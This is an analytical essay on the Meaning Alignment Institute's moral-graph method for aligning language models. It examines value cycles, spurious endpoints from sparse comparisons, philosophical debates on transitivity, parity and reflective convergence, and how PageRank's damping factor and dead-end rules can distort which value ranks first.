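The helper starts with A. She realizes that sorting out her friend's problems mattered because it meant her friend wasn't alone, so she moves to B. Then she realizes that her company mattered because it was calming, so she moves to C. But C doesn't include company, which she had found important in A. She may still need A on some days, so C isn't wiser than A by the institute's definition. If she now realizes that calm mattered mainly because it let her friend deal with practical things, she may return to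 A and complete the loop.

The standard of comparison changes from step to step, even though each step sounds like a small piece of moral learning. It changes because the concern that the two values share differs from step to step. The procedure for writing stories allows this, because GPT-4 works out what two values have in common separately for each pair.

Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they assume some transitivity. They base their claim that it holds for at least one step on a survey in which 89% of participants found their own value's position fair. But a participant who accepts a position between a less wise value and a wiser one has endorsed two links, from the lower value to her own and from her own to the upper one. Transitivity also requires the upper value to be wiser than the lower one, and the survey, as the paper describes it, had no question about that. One more question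 comparing those two values would have tested it.

Philosophers disagree about whether even "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin argues that it may not be, most fully in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). One of his arguments uses a long series of pains, each slightly milder than the one before but lasting much longer. Most people judge each pain to be worse than the one before. Yet the series begins with a period of torture and ends with a minor irritation spread over an enormously long life, and most people think the torture is worse. If all these judgments are correct, "worse than" forms a cycle. Temkin explains the cycle by arguing that which considerations matter can depend on which two options one compares. Duration matters a great deal when one compares two similar pains, but very little when one compares torture with a minor irritation. The helper's loop has the same structure, since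 company decides one comparison and calm decides the next.

John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of any comparative, so "better than" must be transitive for the same reason "taller than" is. On this view, at least one of the judgments about the pains is wrong, however convincing it seems. Other critics doubt our intuitions about immensely long lives, or suspect that the series depends on vagueness, like the argument that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. These are reasonable replies about "better than".

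The same replies don't apply well to the institute's "wiser than". Although the phrase is grammatically a comparative, the institute uses it to mean something like "makes unnecessary", and a relation of that kind need not be transitive. Similarly, one team can beat a second, and the second can beat a third, without the first beating the third.

Charles Taylor's account of moral reasoning, on which Klingefjord and colleagues draw, however, counts against some cycles. For Taylor, people reason about values through transitions, in which someone moves to a new view by clearing up an error or confusion in the old one. Moving back would restore the error, so a real gain in understanding goes only one way. This rules out a loop of two values, since the moves from X to Y and from Y to X can't both clear up an error. It doesn't by itself rule out a loop of three, because the moves from X to Y, Y to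 Z and Z to X don't reverse one another.

Longer loops become impossible if people also keep what they learned earlier. Corrected errors then only accumulate, and nobody can return to a value that contains one of them. A defender of Taylor could say that the helper forgot the importance of company when she moved to C, so her second step was partly a loss. That is plausible as a claim about wisdom, but participants judge only one step in one story, without knowing whether the person has kept the lessons of earlier steps.

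### Do power struggles show up as cycles?

The Meaning Alignment Institute expected cycles mainly from power struggles between groups, but the simplest such conflict doesn't produce a cycle in a majority graph. For example, there is no cycle if 60% of people order three values A, B, C from least wise to wisest and the other 40% order them C, B, A.

| Rule | Arrows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One arrow for every vote | Both directions between every pair | All three values lead to one another |
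| Simple majority | A→B, B→C, A→C | One endpoint, C, and no cycle |
| Majority, without contested links | None | Three endpoints |

If there are two groups, each with its own order, then under majority rule the graph has the same order as the larger group. If the groups are the same size, only arrows that both accept can remain, and those can't form a cycle either. A majority cycle among people who each rank the values consistently therefore needs at least three different orders.

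The institute expected power struggles to appear as cycles, which fits the graph it first proposed. In the August 2023 proposal, each arrow is one person's vote, so two hostile groups would fill the graph with arrows in both directions. By 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were drawing an arrow only where a majority agreed, but they still expected power struggles to appear this way.

A power struggle with three sides can cause a cycle. Suppose three groups have to divide 100 units of money. Plan X gives them 50, 50 and 0, plan Y gives them 0, 60 and 40, and plan Z gives them 40, 0 and 60. The second and third groups prefer Y to X, the first and third prefer Z to Y, and the first and second prefer X to Z. If each group calls the plan that gives it more the wiser one, the majority graph has a cycle. Many power struggles won't cause cycles, though, and the cycles that do appear may have one of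 the other causes.

This weakens the institute's proposed safeguard against misuse by "the numerous against minorities", which was to detect such misuse by looking for cycles. In the 60–40 example, the majority gets its way on every link, so there is no cycle to detect. The rule that discards links with a substantial minority on the other side would catch this case. The few links that the researchers dropped under this rule are therefore a better place to start looking for a power struggle in the data from the 2023 study than the small cycle.

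### How often majority cycles occur

If three people each ordered three values at random, the chance of a majority cycle would be 5.6%. Each person has six possible orders, which gives 216 combinations, and 12 of those produce a cycle. List and colleagues note that when all orders are equally likely, the probability rises with the number of voters and options, but that it can be much lower under more realistic assumptions. They cite several authors from 2000 to 2006 who argue that majority cycles are rare in practice, but add that the wider literature has not yet accepted this.

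Even if cycles are rare in elections, that is reassuring only about Condorcet's kind of cycle. Voters in an election all choose among the same candidates rather than each seeing a different pair, and nobody merges two candidates because their programs sound alike.

One explanation for the rarity is that people often agree on how the options line up, even when they disagree about which is best. List and colleagues give the example of energy policy. Coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. If everyone has a favorite on this line and likes the others less the further they are from that favorite, opinions are *single-peaked*, and majority voting can't produce a cycle. With three options, this means nobody ranks the middle one last. Condorcet's groups violate this condition however one lines up the values, because each value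 is ranked last by one of the groups.

Large populations are rarely single-peaked, so List and colleagues measure how close they come by finding the largest share of people whose orders all fit one line. With three options and no ties, this share can't fall below two-thirds, which is its value for Condorcet's groups. In a million randomly generated sets of orders, they found that one option was more likely to beat every other by majority vote when the share was higher.

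They then applied the measure to Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answer again. After the discussions, opinions were closer to single-peaked. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the best option generally didn't increase, so it doesn't explain the change. This is indirect evidence that discussion makes cycles rarer, because the study measured single-peakedness, which makes cycles less likely, rather than counting cycles.

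The stories in the 2023 study may or may not have a similar effect. Klingefjord and colleagues compare them to deliberation because participants read the reasoning behind a change of values before they vote. In their survey, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. But participants talked to a chatbot rather than to one another, and the median participant took 15 minutes rather than a weekend. Two of the three questions were about abortion and January 6th, which are prominent issues, and List and colleagues found that discussion had the least effect on issues of that kind. There is also no obvious line on which to place values such as curiosity, discipline and a healthy family environment, unlike coal, gas and wind.

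## How a graph comes to have several endpoints

A single missing arrow can create an extra endpoint. If X's only outgoing arrow leads to Y, then X is an endpoint whenever that arrow is missing, whatever the reason. The table gives four possible reasons, using invented votes as examples.

| Why X and Y have no arrow | Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
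| People compared them only in another context | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People disagreed about the direction | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| People see them as different concerns | 2 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

The finished graph has the same gap in all four cases, though only the third is clearly a disagreement.

### Too few comparisons

The 100 arrows in the 2023 study cover at most 2.8% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values. A graph this sparse would have many endpoints even if everyone agreed about which values are wiser.

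Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how many endpoints the actual graph has, but placing the 100 arrows at random among the 85 values gives a benchmark. Each value would have 100/85, or 1.18, outgoing arrows on average, and the chance that it had none would be about *e* to the power −1.18, or 31%. About 26 values would therefore have no outgoing arrow, and about eight of those would have no incoming arrow either.

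A graph can have many endpoints even if people agree completely instead of choosing at random. Suppose everyone ranks all 85 values in the same order, and researchers ask about 100 pairs chosen at random. Every arrow is then correct, and there is exactly one wisest value. But the second-wisest value still looks like an endpoint unless someone compared it with the wisest, and there is only a 2.8% chance that the pair was included. The third-wisest looks like an endpoint unless someone compared it with one of the two above it, and so on down the order. The expected number of endpoints is 1 + 0.972 + 0.972² and so on for 85 terms, which comes to about 32, of which about 31 are false.

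Adding more random comparisons removes extra endpoints slowly. With 1,000 arrows, the same calculation still gives between three and four endpoints, and at 15 votes per arrow and three stories per person, that would take 5,000 participants. Comparing the endpoints with one another takes far fewer participants, since each new arrow between two of them removes one. Going from 32 endpoints to one would take 31 such arrows, or about 155 participants.

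A language model paired cards on similar themes, so the study's comparisons were neither random nor aimed at the endpoints. The actual number of endpoints could therefore be above or below either benchmark.

### Separate contexts and discarded links

Both calculations pool all the contexts. When each context has a separate graph, it has its own endpoints, which don't conflict with those of other contexts. Klingefjord and colleagues think many values that seem to conflict apply in different contexts.

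Keeping situations apart can also leave values uncompared that people would use together. In an extra step of the study, participants saw six cards, some written for the question they had chosen and some for the other two questions, and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own. They selected 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of the others. The software had picked cards that resembled each participant's own value, so this doesn't mean that any card fits any question. But a card in the graph for one question may well deserve comparison with the endpoint for another.

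Discarding contested links can also create endpoints, but at most one for each arrow removed. Removing an arrow changes the exits of only the value it started from, so a component that doesn't contain that value can't become terminal. If the two links that the institute dropped over their direction would each have become one arrow, dropping them added at most two endpoints, far fewer than the 26 or 32 that sparse comparison alone could produce. Links could also fail the institute's entropy test, for example because voters split between "wiser" and "unrelated". Neither account of the study gives the number of those links.

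### Islands and forks

Two endpoints are *islands* if no value has paths to both. In the eight-value example from the first section, S and the loop A-B-C are islands, because P, Q and R lead only to S, while T leads only to the loop. An extra arrow from T to S would make T a *fork*, a value from which arrows lead to two different endpoints. Someone starting from T could then accept upgrades that end at S or in the loop, and no later upgrade would bring the two routes together.

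A fork is better evidence than islands that moral learning can lead people from the same value to different endpoints. A fork requires people to have considered the same starting value and judged moves from it to two different values to be gains in wisdom, whereas islands can exist simply because nobody read a story that connects them.

A fork is still not strong evidence of real divergence. If the study's 100 arrows were random, about 28 of the 85 values would have two or more outgoing arrows, so forks would be common by chance. The two endpoints may also lack a connecting arrow only because nobody compared them. And the two moves may be compatible. Someone who used to give blunt advice might learn to ask questions first and also to admit what she doesn't know. Each lesson could replace her old habit without ruling out the other. A fork is a sign of real divergence only if people who take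 one route have reason to reject the other.

Some paths split and then rejoin. In an example from the Meaning Alignment Institute, ChatGPT answers a hard question with a bulleted list of viewpoints. Participants thought it wiser to help the user find human mentors or explore different options, and wiser still to help her think critically about the perspectives. If finding mentors and exploring options both lead to critical thinking, as the description suggests, the split doesn't add an endpoint.

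The institute also searched its data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values, but each judged the same third value to be wiser than their own. It reports many such cases, which is evidence of convergence on a divisive topic. But each person judged only the step from their own value, so the evidence doesn't cover whole paths.

The abortion question may have produced more than one endpoint. The winning value in the graph's branch on religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT considers the user's relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a different value, "Informed Autonomy", which rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say whether a path connects the two. If none does, both could be endpoints for the same question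 from the same Christian girl, and it would matter a great deal whether participants saw them as rivals or had never compared them.

### A shift in focus

The study's clearest example of two different concerns comes from the parenting question. Participants judged the move from discipline to curiosity to be a gain in wisdom, but not the move from curiosity to a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call the second move a "shift in focus".

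On these judgments alone, discipline leads to curiosity and the family value is connected to neither, so the graph has two endpoints without any disagreement. However, the 2024 paper gives no vote counts for this pair, so it is hard to tell whether most people considered the values unrelated or opinions were split.

Klingefjord and colleagues add that there is no obvious balancing value a parent could use to decide when each of the two applies. But a later participant might still propose one, such as noticing whether a child is bored or lonely, then helping him explore or bringing the family together accordingly. If people judged this wiser than both older values, each would have an arrow to it, and the two endpoints would become one. New cards can also add endpoints, since every card starts without arrows. The number of endpoints therefore depends partly on who has taken part so far and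 what they thought to propose.

### Incomparability and parity

Perhaps nobody could write a card that settles which of two values should prevail. Philosophers call two options *incomparable* if one is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as the other, and no other comparison of value holds between them. The usual argument for such cases is the *small-improvement argument*, which Joseph Raz, among others, developed. Suppose someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist judges, after much thought, that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But she may well still judge neither to be better after the raise. The careers were therefore not equal to begin with, and since neither was better, none of the three standard relations holds.

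Ruth Chang, whose idea of a more comprehensive value Klingefjord and colleagues use, accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that such options must be incomparable. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, two options can be *on a par*. She compares, for example, the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equal either, because a small improvement to one wouldn't make him the more creative. Chang then imagines an artist who is clearly worse than Mozart and improves in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with the bad artist, and she finds it implausible that one tiny step could make two comparable artists incomparable. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, and that if neither is better and they aren't equal, they are on a par.

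John Broome objects that "better than" may be vague. Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact salary at which law becomes the better career. Over some range of salaries, it would be neither true nor false that law is better, and a small raise could leave the salary within that range. The small-improvement argument would then show only that no standard relation clearly holds, which is not enough to establish either incomparability or parity. Chang replies that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by decree, but a decree about which career is better would leave the question open. This seems right about how such choices feel, but a chooser might feel the same way if one career were better and they just didn't know which.

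A missing arrow in a wiser-than graph is much weaker evidence that two values are on a par than the clarinettist's dilemma is, because the institute's "wiser than" is stricter than the "better than" that Chang and Broome disagree about. If a parent ranks curiosity well above a healthy family environment but still needs both, the graph has no arrow even though the values are comparable. To find values on a par, researchers would have to ask which matters more in the context, improve one card slightly, and ask again. If the answer was "neither" both times, more votes on the same pair would probably not remove the second endpoint.

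### Would ideal reflection end in one place?

Even a survey that compared every pair would record only what people think now. With more time and knowledge, they might agree on a single endpoint or disagree more.

Some proposals for AI depend on whether people's values converge. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast their method with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI system does what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky's definition covers only wishes where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so the system has little guidance if few wishes converge. A moral graph relies on people's judgments about single steps rather than on imagined ideal selves, but a developer who hopes for one endpoint per context is also hoping that those judgments converge.

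According to one popular view in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. On this view, she can be wrong about her own values even if no moral facts exist apart from anyone's attitudes. But someone has to specify the ideal. More information corrects mistakes about means, as when a donor learns that a charity doesn't save lives. It is much less clear how information could settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake, such as loyalty and fairness. Different ways of settling it produce different ideal selves, and the facts alone don't favor one of them.

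The order of experiences may matter too. Someone who cares for a dying parent and then reads moral philosophy may end up with different values from someone who does the same things in the opposite order. Asking each of them whether her route was a good one won't show whose route was better, because each is likely to approve of the route that formed her. The transition stories in the 2023 study have a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a plausible gain, so a narrator's approval of her own change isn't evidence that the opposite move would have been a loss.

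Simulations can test a simplified version of this worry. They model *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates groups of ten reasoners who never talk to one another. Each reasoner accepts or rejects each of 32 cases, which differ in five yes-or-no features. Its rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case contradicts the rule, the reasoner may change the central case, change the limit, drop the intuition or postpone the case. In this model, every reasoner necessarily reaches an equilibrium.

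When the ten reasoners started from diverse rules, they ended in close to ten different equilibria. Starting from the same rule reduced that number, but the more intuitions they had, the more they diverged, because each conflict was another chance to revise the rule in a different direction. The number of equilibria stayed low when the reasoners shared a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of the features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people share all of these, and suspect that real communities reach agreement partly by interacting.

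The simulation is good evidence that solitary reflection doesn't guarantee agreement, but poor evidence of how far apart people would end up. The model has 128 possible equilibria, leaving out trivial ones, and ten random picks from 128 would also give between nine and ten different results on average. Two reasoners count as diverging even if they sort nearly all the cases alike. A reasoner also can't take back a case it has accepted, so its early decisions constrain all its later ones.

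Beisbart, Betz and Brun published a different model in 2021, which favors simple theories with broad scope, and simulations with it show more convergence. Reasoners accept or reject up to seven sentences linked by random arguments. Among runs that ended in full equilibrium, about 870 starting positions typically led to 22 final ones. The share of pairs whose views could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Giving more weight to simplicity and scope increased agreement. Yet for every sentence, some starting positions led reasoners to accept it and others led them to reject it. If human reflection works like this, a complete wiser-than graph would have far fewer endpoints than values, but more than one.

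The case for full convergence rests partly on history. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, and takes this as evidence that rational, informed people would converge in their moral judgments. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* considers explanations for such agreement that don't rely on objective morality. For instance, people may agree because one group conquered another, or because they copied their richest neighbors. Past agreement of this kind would be poor evidence of what people would conclude if they reflected freely.

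People might also converge by deferring to one another. If everyone is careful and well informed, each person has some reason to treat other people's intuitions as evidence and give her own no special weight. They could then agree on what to do while their intuitions still differed. This argument is strongest if there are moral facts that intuitions can be right or wrong about. Someone who thinks her values are simply her own has less reason to average them with a stranger's.

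A good outcome may not require a single endpoint. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think humanity is more likely to come to aim for a very good future through partial convergence on the right moral view, combined with trade and compromise, than through widespread convergence. In a wiser-than graph, this would mean a few endpoints whose supporters reach a deal. Klingefjord and colleagues decided against using bargaining to combine values because participants would have to share which trade-offs they would accept, which limits how many people can take part. A developer who wanted such a deal would have to collect that information separately, since the graph's arrows don't record it.

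## What PageRank does to cycles and endpoints

PageRank gives every value a score and usually ranks one first, so a developer who wants one value for each context can usually get one, even when the graph has several endpoints or its only endpoint is a loop. But the scores don't show whether the top value is an undisputed endpoint, part of an unresolved loop, or a value that people think they can improve on. Which of these ranks first can depend on a software setting unrelated to anyone's votes.

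### A walker that sometimes jumps

PageRank scores a value by the share of time an imaginary walker spends there. At each step, with probability *d* (the damping factor, usually 0.85), the walker follows an arrow out of its current value, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise it jumps to a value picked at random from the whole graph. In the long run, the shares for all the values settle to fixed numbers, which are the PageRank scores and add up to 1.

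The walker can arrive at a value in two ways. If the graph has *n* values, random jumps contribute (1 − *d*)/*n* to each one. An arrow from *u* to *v* contributes *d* times the score of *u*, divided by the number of arrows that leave *u*, because the walker can take only one of them. Writing L(*u*) for that number, the score of *v* is

```
PR(v) = (1 - d)/n + d × [ PR(u1)/L(u1) + PR(u2)/L(u2) + ... ]
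```

where *u1*, *u2* and so on are the values with an arrow to *v*. Without the jumps, the walker would sooner or later enter a terminal component and never leave, so every value outside the terminal components would score 0.

This formula assumes that every value has an outgoing arrow, but terminal values, which a developer hopes to find, have none. Avrachenkov, Litvak and Pham, in *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor*, list three things the walker could do at such a dead end: stay there, go back to a value that leads there, or jump to a random value. The original PageRank model uses the random jump. That makes sense for someone browsing the web, who has to start again somewhere after reaching a page without links, but less sense for moral learning, where a value without outgoing arrows may be the wisest one.

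### Why the institute chose PageRank

Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because it lets support from one person's upgrade carry through another's, as in the example of Alice, Betty and Carla. They compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone in the world to name the best person they know and then following the referrals, instead of asking everyone to vote for a candidate.

The paper's evidence that this works is the rise of "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of the 60 chats where participants said they had had or considered an abortion. PageRank moved this value to the top, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This fits the idea that PageRank can find expertise that a plain vote misses. But it is one value in one scenario, and the value might also have risen because many cards happened to lead to it.

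In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a different method, in which a parameter *h* limits how far up a chain support can travel. The proposal doesn't specify a value for *h* or give a formula.

PageRank has no such cutoff. Support shrinks by 15% with each arrow, so 85% is left after one arrow, 72% after two and 44% after five. In a graph without dead ends, the walker spends 61% of its time at values reached by following at least three arrows in a row. Much of a PageRank score can therefore come from chains longer than the single step for which Klingefjord and colleagues think "wiser than" carries over. With a damping factor of 0.5, the 61% would fall to 12.5%.

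### The eight-value example

In the eight-value graph from the first section, P, Q and R each point to S, while only T points into the loop of A, B and C.

It is easiest to measure the scores in units, where one unit is the score of a value that no arrow leads to. P, Q, R and T then have 1 unit each. S has 1 unit from jumps plus 85% of a unit from each of P, Q and R, or 3.55 in total. For the loop there are three equations:

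- A = 1 + 0.85 (from T) + 0.85 × C
- B = 1 + 0.85 × A
- C = 1 + 0.85 × B

The solution is 8.87 units for A, 8.54 for B and 8.26 for C. If the walker jumps from S to a random value, those jumps are spread evenly over the graph and don't affect the proportions. The eight values total 33.22 units, and dividing by this total gives the first row below. The other rows give the results if the walker does something else at S, or if the researchers delete the loop's arrows.

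| Treatment | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walker jumps from S to a random value | 0.107 | 0.267 | 0.257 | 0.249 |
| The walker goes back from S to P, Q or R | 0.240 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| The walker stays at S | 0.444 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| Researchers delete the loop's three arrows, and the walker jumps from dead ends | 0.311 | 0.162 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

With the usual rule for dead ends, every member of the loop scores more than twice as much as S. With either of the other two rules, S comes first, although the votes are the same. So an unresolved loop can outrank an undisputed endpoint because of a software default.

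The loop scores so high because a walker that enters it stays until its next random jump, making 6.67 visits on average. A walker that arrives at S makes one visit and leaves. S would need ten values pointing to it to overtake A, which has only one arrow from outside the loop.

A fixed limit on steps would not have this effect if each supporter counted only once. Suppose each value has one supporter, who also counts as backing every value up to *h* arrows away. With a limit of one arrow, S has four supporters, A has three, and B and C have two each. With a limit of three or more, all four values have four supporters. The values in the loop can match S's count but never exceed it, because going around the loop again adds no new supporters.

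Klingefjord and colleagues do not state the damping factor or the rule for dead ends used in the 2023 study, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report refers readers to the code for how the graph was aggregated. The choice of rule could affect a large part of the graph, since sparse comparison alone could leave about 26 of the 85 values without an outgoing arrow.

Letting the walker stay at dead ends causes a different problem. It multiplies the score of every value without an outgoing arrow by 6.67, whether or not anyone judged that value wise. A card that nobody compared with another would get 6.67 units. A value that six others point to, but that itself points to a wiser one, would get only 6.1 if nothing points to those six. Anyone who uses this rule should therefore remove the unconnected cards first.

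### The order inside the loop

The 2023 study ignored the arrows in the one cycle it found, as in the last row of the table. This ranks S highest, but it also separates A from B and C. A scores higher than B and C only because T still points to it, while B and C drop to the score of values that no arrow points to.

Even in the intact loop, A comes first only because the arrow from T enters there. People judged B wiser than A and C wiser than B, yet the scores run A, B, C from highest to lowest. Removing only the arrow from C to A reverses that order, with C at 0.210, B at 0.170 and A at 0.122. S then has the highest score, 0.234.

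These lower ranks could influence a model too. Besides training on the top value for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest generating an answer for every value that applies and ranking the answers by the values' positions in the graph. A model trained on the scores of the intact loop would learn to rank A above B and B above C, although the majority chose the opposite in both comparisons.

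### Damping close to 1

A higher damping factor means fewer random jumps, so one might expect the scores to follow people's judgments more closely. Avrachenkov, Litvak and Pham (2007), in *Distribution of PageRank Mass Among Principle Components of the Web*, prove what happens as the damping factor approaches 1. Every value outside the terminal components falls to 0, and the total score of terminal component *i* approaches

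```
n_i/n + (1/n) × 1ᵀ (I − T)⁻¹ R_i 1
```

Here *n_i* is the number of values in component *i*. The matrix T contains the probabilities of moving between values outside the terminal components, and R_i contains those of moving from these values into component *i*. I is the identity matrix, and each bare 1 in the product is a column of ones that sums the entries. The inverse (I − T)⁻¹ gives the average number of visits to each outside value before the walker leaves for good. Multiplying by R_i turns these visits into the chance of ending in component *i*.

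The limit is component *i*'s average absorption probability, which is the chance that a walker who starts at a random value and never makes a damping jump ends up in that component. PageRank divides this score among the component's values in proportion to the time the walker spends at each.

In the example, the result depends on what the walker does at S. If the walker stays there, S is a terminal component. One of the eight values is S and three others lead to it, so S approaches 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2. The loop gets 3/8 for its own members and 1/8 for T, so A, B and C approach 1/6 each. If the walker jumps from S, S effectively has an arrow to every value, including those in the loop. The loop is then the only terminal component, so S approaches 0 and A, B and C approach 1/3 each.

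| Damping factor | S, walker jumps | A, walker jumps | S, walker stays | A, walker stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.219 | 0.149 |
| 0.50 | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.313 | 0.161 |
| 0.85 | 0.107 | 0.267 | 0.444 | 0.166 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.328 | 0.496 | 0.167 |
| Limit at 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |

With the usual rule, raising the damping factor therefore makes the problem worse. S ranks first only if the damping factor is below about 0.47. If the walker instead stays at S, S ranks first at every damping factor above 0.

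The same thing happens on the web. Avrachenkov and colleagues collected about 319,000 pages from the site of INRIA, a French computer science institute, and about 764,000 pages starting from French mathematics and computer science laboratories. Because they used the random-jump rule, a single page without links could not trap the walker, but small groups of pages that linked only to one another still could. These groups, with the pages that led only to them, made up 5.6% of the first collection and 0.5% of the second. At a damping factor of 0.85, they received 1.95 and 3.44 times their fair share (the score they would have if all pages scored equally). The loop in the example gets 2.06 times its fair share.

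Avrachenkov and colleagues recommend a damping factor of about 1/2 instead. They argue that someone looking for a page rarely clicks more than two links deep before trying a new search. In the example, this value nearly eliminates A's lead over S.

Another option is to average the PageRank scores over all damping factors from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one. Bauckhage (2014), in *Marginalizing over the PageRank Damping Factor*, derives a formula for this average and traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Paolo Boldi. In the example, the winner still depends on the rule for dead ends. The average is about 0.20 for A and 0.15 for S if the walker jumps from S, but about 0.16 for A and 0.31 for S if it stays.

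### Rank reversals without a dead end

Changing the damping factor can also reverse ranks when the graph has no dead ends. Son and colleagues tested this on Stanford University's web pages. When they raised the damping factor from 0.85 to 0.95, about 4% of all pairs of pages, roughly 1.6 billion, switched order. Even among the top 50 pages, some rank numbers as much as tripled. The ranking was most stable with a damping factor of around 0.65, though Son and colleagues don't know whether that holds for other networks.

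They also built a network of ten pages that form a single strongly connected component. Two other standard measures of importance favored the same page, but PageRank favored it only at damping factors below about 0.7. Son and colleagues attribute this to "pockets", groups of pages with many links among themselves and few links out. A walker usually takes a while to leave a pocket, which raises the scores of the pages inside.

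A loop with an exit, the kind that seemed least troubling in the first section, is a pocket of this sort. Suppose A, B and C form a loop as before, T points to A, and C also points to S, which has no other incoming arrows. S is now the only endpoint, the one value that nobody improved on. With damping at 0.85 and random jumps from dead ends, C has 4.60 units, B has 4.23, A has 3.80 and S has 2.95, so S ranks below all three members of the loop.

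### Endpoints and forks without a loop

PageRank can also give misleading rankings in a graph with no cycles. Suppose three values point to S, one value points to another endpoint, U, and no arrow connects the two groups. S then has 3.55 units and U has 1.85. S ranks higher because more values lead to it, although nobody in the study judged it wiser than U or anything else in U's group.

That number depends partly on how the software merges cards. If P, Q and R are three wordings of one value, merging them leaves S with one incoming arrow and 1.85 units, the same as U. Basic PageRank also gives an arrow with 55% support the same weight as a unanimous one. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say whether they weighted arrows by votes.

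PageRank can rank a value above the values that people judged wiser than it. Suppose five values point to H, and H points to two wiser values, X and Y, which have no other arrows. H has 1 + 5 × 0.85 = 5.25 units. X and Y each receive half of what H passes on, so each has 1 + 0.85 × 5.25/2 = 3.23 units. A developer who looks up the top value would get H instead of X or Y.

Even with one incoming arrow instead of five, H scores higher than X and Y, with 1.85 units to their 1.79 each. If H leads to only one wiser value, seven incoming arrows are enough to put H ahead of it, by 6.95 units to 6.91. The more improvements people find on a value, the less score each improvement gets from it, because the value's outgoing score is split among them.

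If the walker stays at dead ends, X and Y rank far above H. But if X and Y each lead to a value judged wiser still, they aren't dead ends, and H outranks both under either rule. A developer can catch the worst cases by checking whether the top-ranked value has an outgoing arrow. If it does, people judged at least one other value wiser, and the developer should have a reason for not using that one.

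### BallotRank

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) adapts PageRank for elections in which voters rank the candidates. For each pair of candidates, an arrow runs from the loser to the winner, weighted by the winner's margin in votes. A random walker leaving a candidate with several losses is more likely to follow the arrow for a heavier defeat.

These weights have no effect in an isolated three-way loop. Each candidate has lost only once, so there is only one arrow to follow, whether the margin was 5 votes or 5,000. Plain PageRank therefore gives all three the same score. Todd and Volić break the tie with self-loops, arrows from a candidate back to itself. Each self-loop's weight is the candidate's total winning margin divided by the sum of those totals for all candidates. A candidate who wins by a lot and loses by a little keeps more of their score at each step.

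In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Without damping, PageRank orders candidates in a three-way loop by their winning margin divided by their losing margin. Hutchinson ranks first with 6.5, followed by Resnick with 1.86 and Manigo with 0.08. But their scores are almost equal, at 33.5%, 33.3% and 33.2%, because a self-loop weighs less than 1 and the other arrows weigh dozens or hundreds.

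The method gives a similar result for the three invented links with 20 voters each. The margins are 14 votes for A→B, 10 for B→C and 5 for C→A. Without damping, C scores 34.2%, B 33.5% and A 32.3%. Entering the margins as shares of the voters instead of votes gives C 42.6%, B 35.2% and A 22.3%. The order stays the same, but the size of C's lead depends on the unit, so it is a poor measure of how clearly people favored C.

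Todd and Volić tested BallotRank on 22,309 online polls and 1,936 other elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia. The easy cases were the 18,345 contests in which one option beat every other by majority vote, and BallotRank picked that option every time at all four damping factors they tried. BallotRank chose the same winner as three established voting methods in only six of the 16 American and Scottish elections that had no such option.

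In four of the 16 elections, BallotRank's winner depended on the damping factor. One was a 2022 council election in Aberdeenshire, Scotland, where three candidates formed a loop at the top. BallotRank chose Smith at damping factors up to 0.85 and Grant above that, while the three other methods chose Payne. Smith did best against the candidates outside the loop, whose scores matter more at low damping factors, when the walker jumps often. Todd and Volić regard the disagreement with other methods as an advantage, because BallotRank uses more of the information in the votes. Using more information is a reason to expect different winners, but it doesn't show that they are better.

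The method has two other weaknesses that would matter for value cards. Todd and Volić construct an election in which moving a candidate up on two ballots drops that candidate from second place to third. In another, they add a near-copy of the winner next to it on every ballot, and a different candidate wins. Near-copies are hard to avoid when hundreds of people describe their values in their own words.

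BallotRank also doesn't solve the problem of several endpoints. Todd and Volić set aside graphs with more than one dead end because they don't expect them in elections. When voters compare every pair of candidates and there are no ties, a graph can't have two terminal components, because some arrow would have to run between them. A graph as sparse as the one from the 2023 study could have more than one.

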